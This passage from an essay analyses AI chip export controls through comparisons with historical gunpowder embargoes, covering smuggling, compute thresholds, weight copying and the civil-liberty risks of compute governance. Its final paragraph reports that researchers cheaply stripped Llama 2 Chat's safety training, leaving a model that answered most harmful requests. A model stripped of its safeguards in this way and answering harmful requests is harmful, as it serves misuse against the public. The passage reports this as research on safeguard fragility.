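| Large and small efforts | Tons for a siege, a bag for a village | Tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, a few dozen or fewer to run one |

The supply of chips is far more concentrated than the supply of saltpeter ever was. At its height the East India Company controlled the main export port, but villagers elsewhere could still scrape up saltpeter. Advanced chips can't be made by such simple means. The United States does not control every stage of production, since TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. Whereas the Company had its own troops in Bengal, the United States relies on the cooperation of allies and claims authority over foreign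 goods made with American technology.

Ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, but a second developer at least knows it can work. Sastry and colleagues note that Chinese companies may also make fairly advanced chips with older machines, at lower efficiency. Germany's nine-month switch to synthetic nitrate in 1914–15 is a poor guide to how long China will need, because BASF had solved the hardest problems before the blockade, while China is still trying to solve its own under export controls.

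The main dispute in American chip policy is whether the controls will speed up that effort. Huang argues that selling chips to China makes the country depend on American technology, while a ban forces Chinese chipmakers to improve. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that sales would help China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

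Huang's argument gets some support from the American colonists, who let their powder mills decay while British powder was cheap. But those mills were private businesses, and no colonial government made a sustained effort to save them. France, by contrast, rebuilt its saltpeter industry even though it could buy from India. Beijing's limits on H200 imports look more like the French case, and a seller can hardly make a country dependent on goods that its government refuses.

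A ban on chips gives Chinese makers a protected market, as Huang says, but how quickly they can use it depends on their access to chipmaking tools. If Chinese factories cannot get the best tools, extra demand will raise prices and profits sooner than it raises the number of good chips. The case for denying chips is therefore much stronger when the tools are restricted too.

Smuggling chips in bulk is not especially difficult. A server holding eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 10,000 chips in their servers weigh roughly 160 tonnes, a quarter of the weight of gunpowder that Britain used in a year of the Seven Years' War. Running the chips is hard to hide from a power company, because at 10.2 kilowatts a server, 10,000 of them need nearly 13 megawatts before cooling. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

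### A large effort and a small one

A control on chips or gunpowder that stops a large effort may barely hinder a small one. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s or H200s would take to complete three amounts of training. Like Sastry and colleagues' cost estimate, it assumes that the chips run at 30 percent of their top speed.

| Chips | 10²³ operations (more than AlphaFold 2 needed) | 2 × 10²⁵ operations (GPT-4) | 10²⁶ operations |
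|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 16 months | 270 years | 1,300 years |
| 750 | 5 days | 2.8 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 9 hours | 11 weeks | 13 months |
| 100,000 | 1 hour | 8 days | 6 weeks |

A customer just under the remote-access threshold could not train even a GPT-4-scale model in a useful time. The largest training runs doubled in size about every six months between 2010 and early 2024. If that rate has held since GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs are now about 180 times larger, and 10,000 chips would need nearly 40 years to complete one. The threshold is therefore quite strict for a customer trying to match the leading developers.

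Chip controls are much less effective against specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which 750 chips could complete in less than a week. A dangerous biology model might need no more. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute would either miss such a model or burden much harmless research.

The limit also weakens with time, because better algorithms get the same performance from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would fit on 750 in under four years. If it halves every eight months, that would take two and a half years. But the leading developers can use the same improvements on far more chips. A control on compute can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as more compute still makes better models, but it only delays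 the spread of any particular ability. Delay may be enough in a contest between states, but it helps less if the fear is that a small group will acquire one dangerous ability.

### Chips keep working and weights can be copied

An embargo on gunpowder became more effective as the enemy used up its supply, but AI chips are not used up when they run. A country that had 100,000 chips on the day of the ban will still have most of them a year later, losing only those that break down.

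A chip embargo thus mainly limits growth, which can still hurt in a fast race. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps doubling every six months, a stock of chips that could complete such a run in three months today would need four years to complete one begun two years from now. If the race slowed, the old chips would keep their value and the embargo would matter less.

Chips last long enough for regulators to control how they are used after sale, whereas officials could not recall gunpowder once a merchant had sold it. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre may need a new licence for chips it has already installed if it starts renting them to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls this new regulatory ground. The requirement is enforceable mainly because large data centres cannot easily move and want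 to buy more chips.

Model weights are much harder to control than chips. They contain the result of months of training, and someone who copies them needs only enough chips to run the model. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen, and small models can run on a phone. Copied weights also remain usable indefinitely, unlike the stocks in the magazines that rebels captured at Delhi in 1857, which they used up.

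Many developers publish their models' weights, so a group can get them without theft. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a group denied the chips for training can't lead the field, but it can still use a model that would have been nearly the best in the world a few months earlier. The group would still need many chips to serve millions of users or run thousands of copies at once.

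The United States briefly had export controls on some AI model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced them. Now that those controls are gone, its AI export rules concentrate on chips and the equipment for making them. This resembles the Brussels Act of 1890, which put its strictest limits on the weapons that customs officers could stop.

### Foreign rivals and a government's own citizens

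Nearly all of these rules are meant to deny chips to foreign states and their companies, and none of the export rules was designed to stop Americans from building or using AI. An American company can buy as many Blackwell chips as it can afford and needs no licence to own them at home. The conditions on H200 exports even protected American companies' place in the queue.

Some governments have imposed extra duties on domestic developers based on how much compute they use to train a model. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets additional requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such rules let officials identify who is training large models, but do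 not ration chips.

Sastry and colleagues discuss much stronger measures, including an international register of chips, hardware that officials could disable remotely, and training runs that could start only with several parties' consent. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) compares the last idea to nuclear weapon locks that take more than one person to open.

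The same proposals could give a government great power over its own people. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. An official who can switch off a dangerous training run can also switch off the computers of a newspaper or a political opponent. Software that auditors use to check whether a chip has left Malaysia for China could also let a government find out which of its own citizens has one. This domestic risk is easy to overlook while the controls are aimed at other countries. Companies might also use the licensing system to keep out competitors.

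Sastry and colleagues propose safeguards that include leaving small-scale and consumer computing alone, collecting as little private information as possible, reviewing the thresholds at least every year, and letting courts review officials' decisions. These would protect most individuals, but would also leave people able to do a good deal with unmonitored chips. In 2023, researchers with a single graphics processor and $200 removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. The altered model answered the vast majority of their harmful requests.
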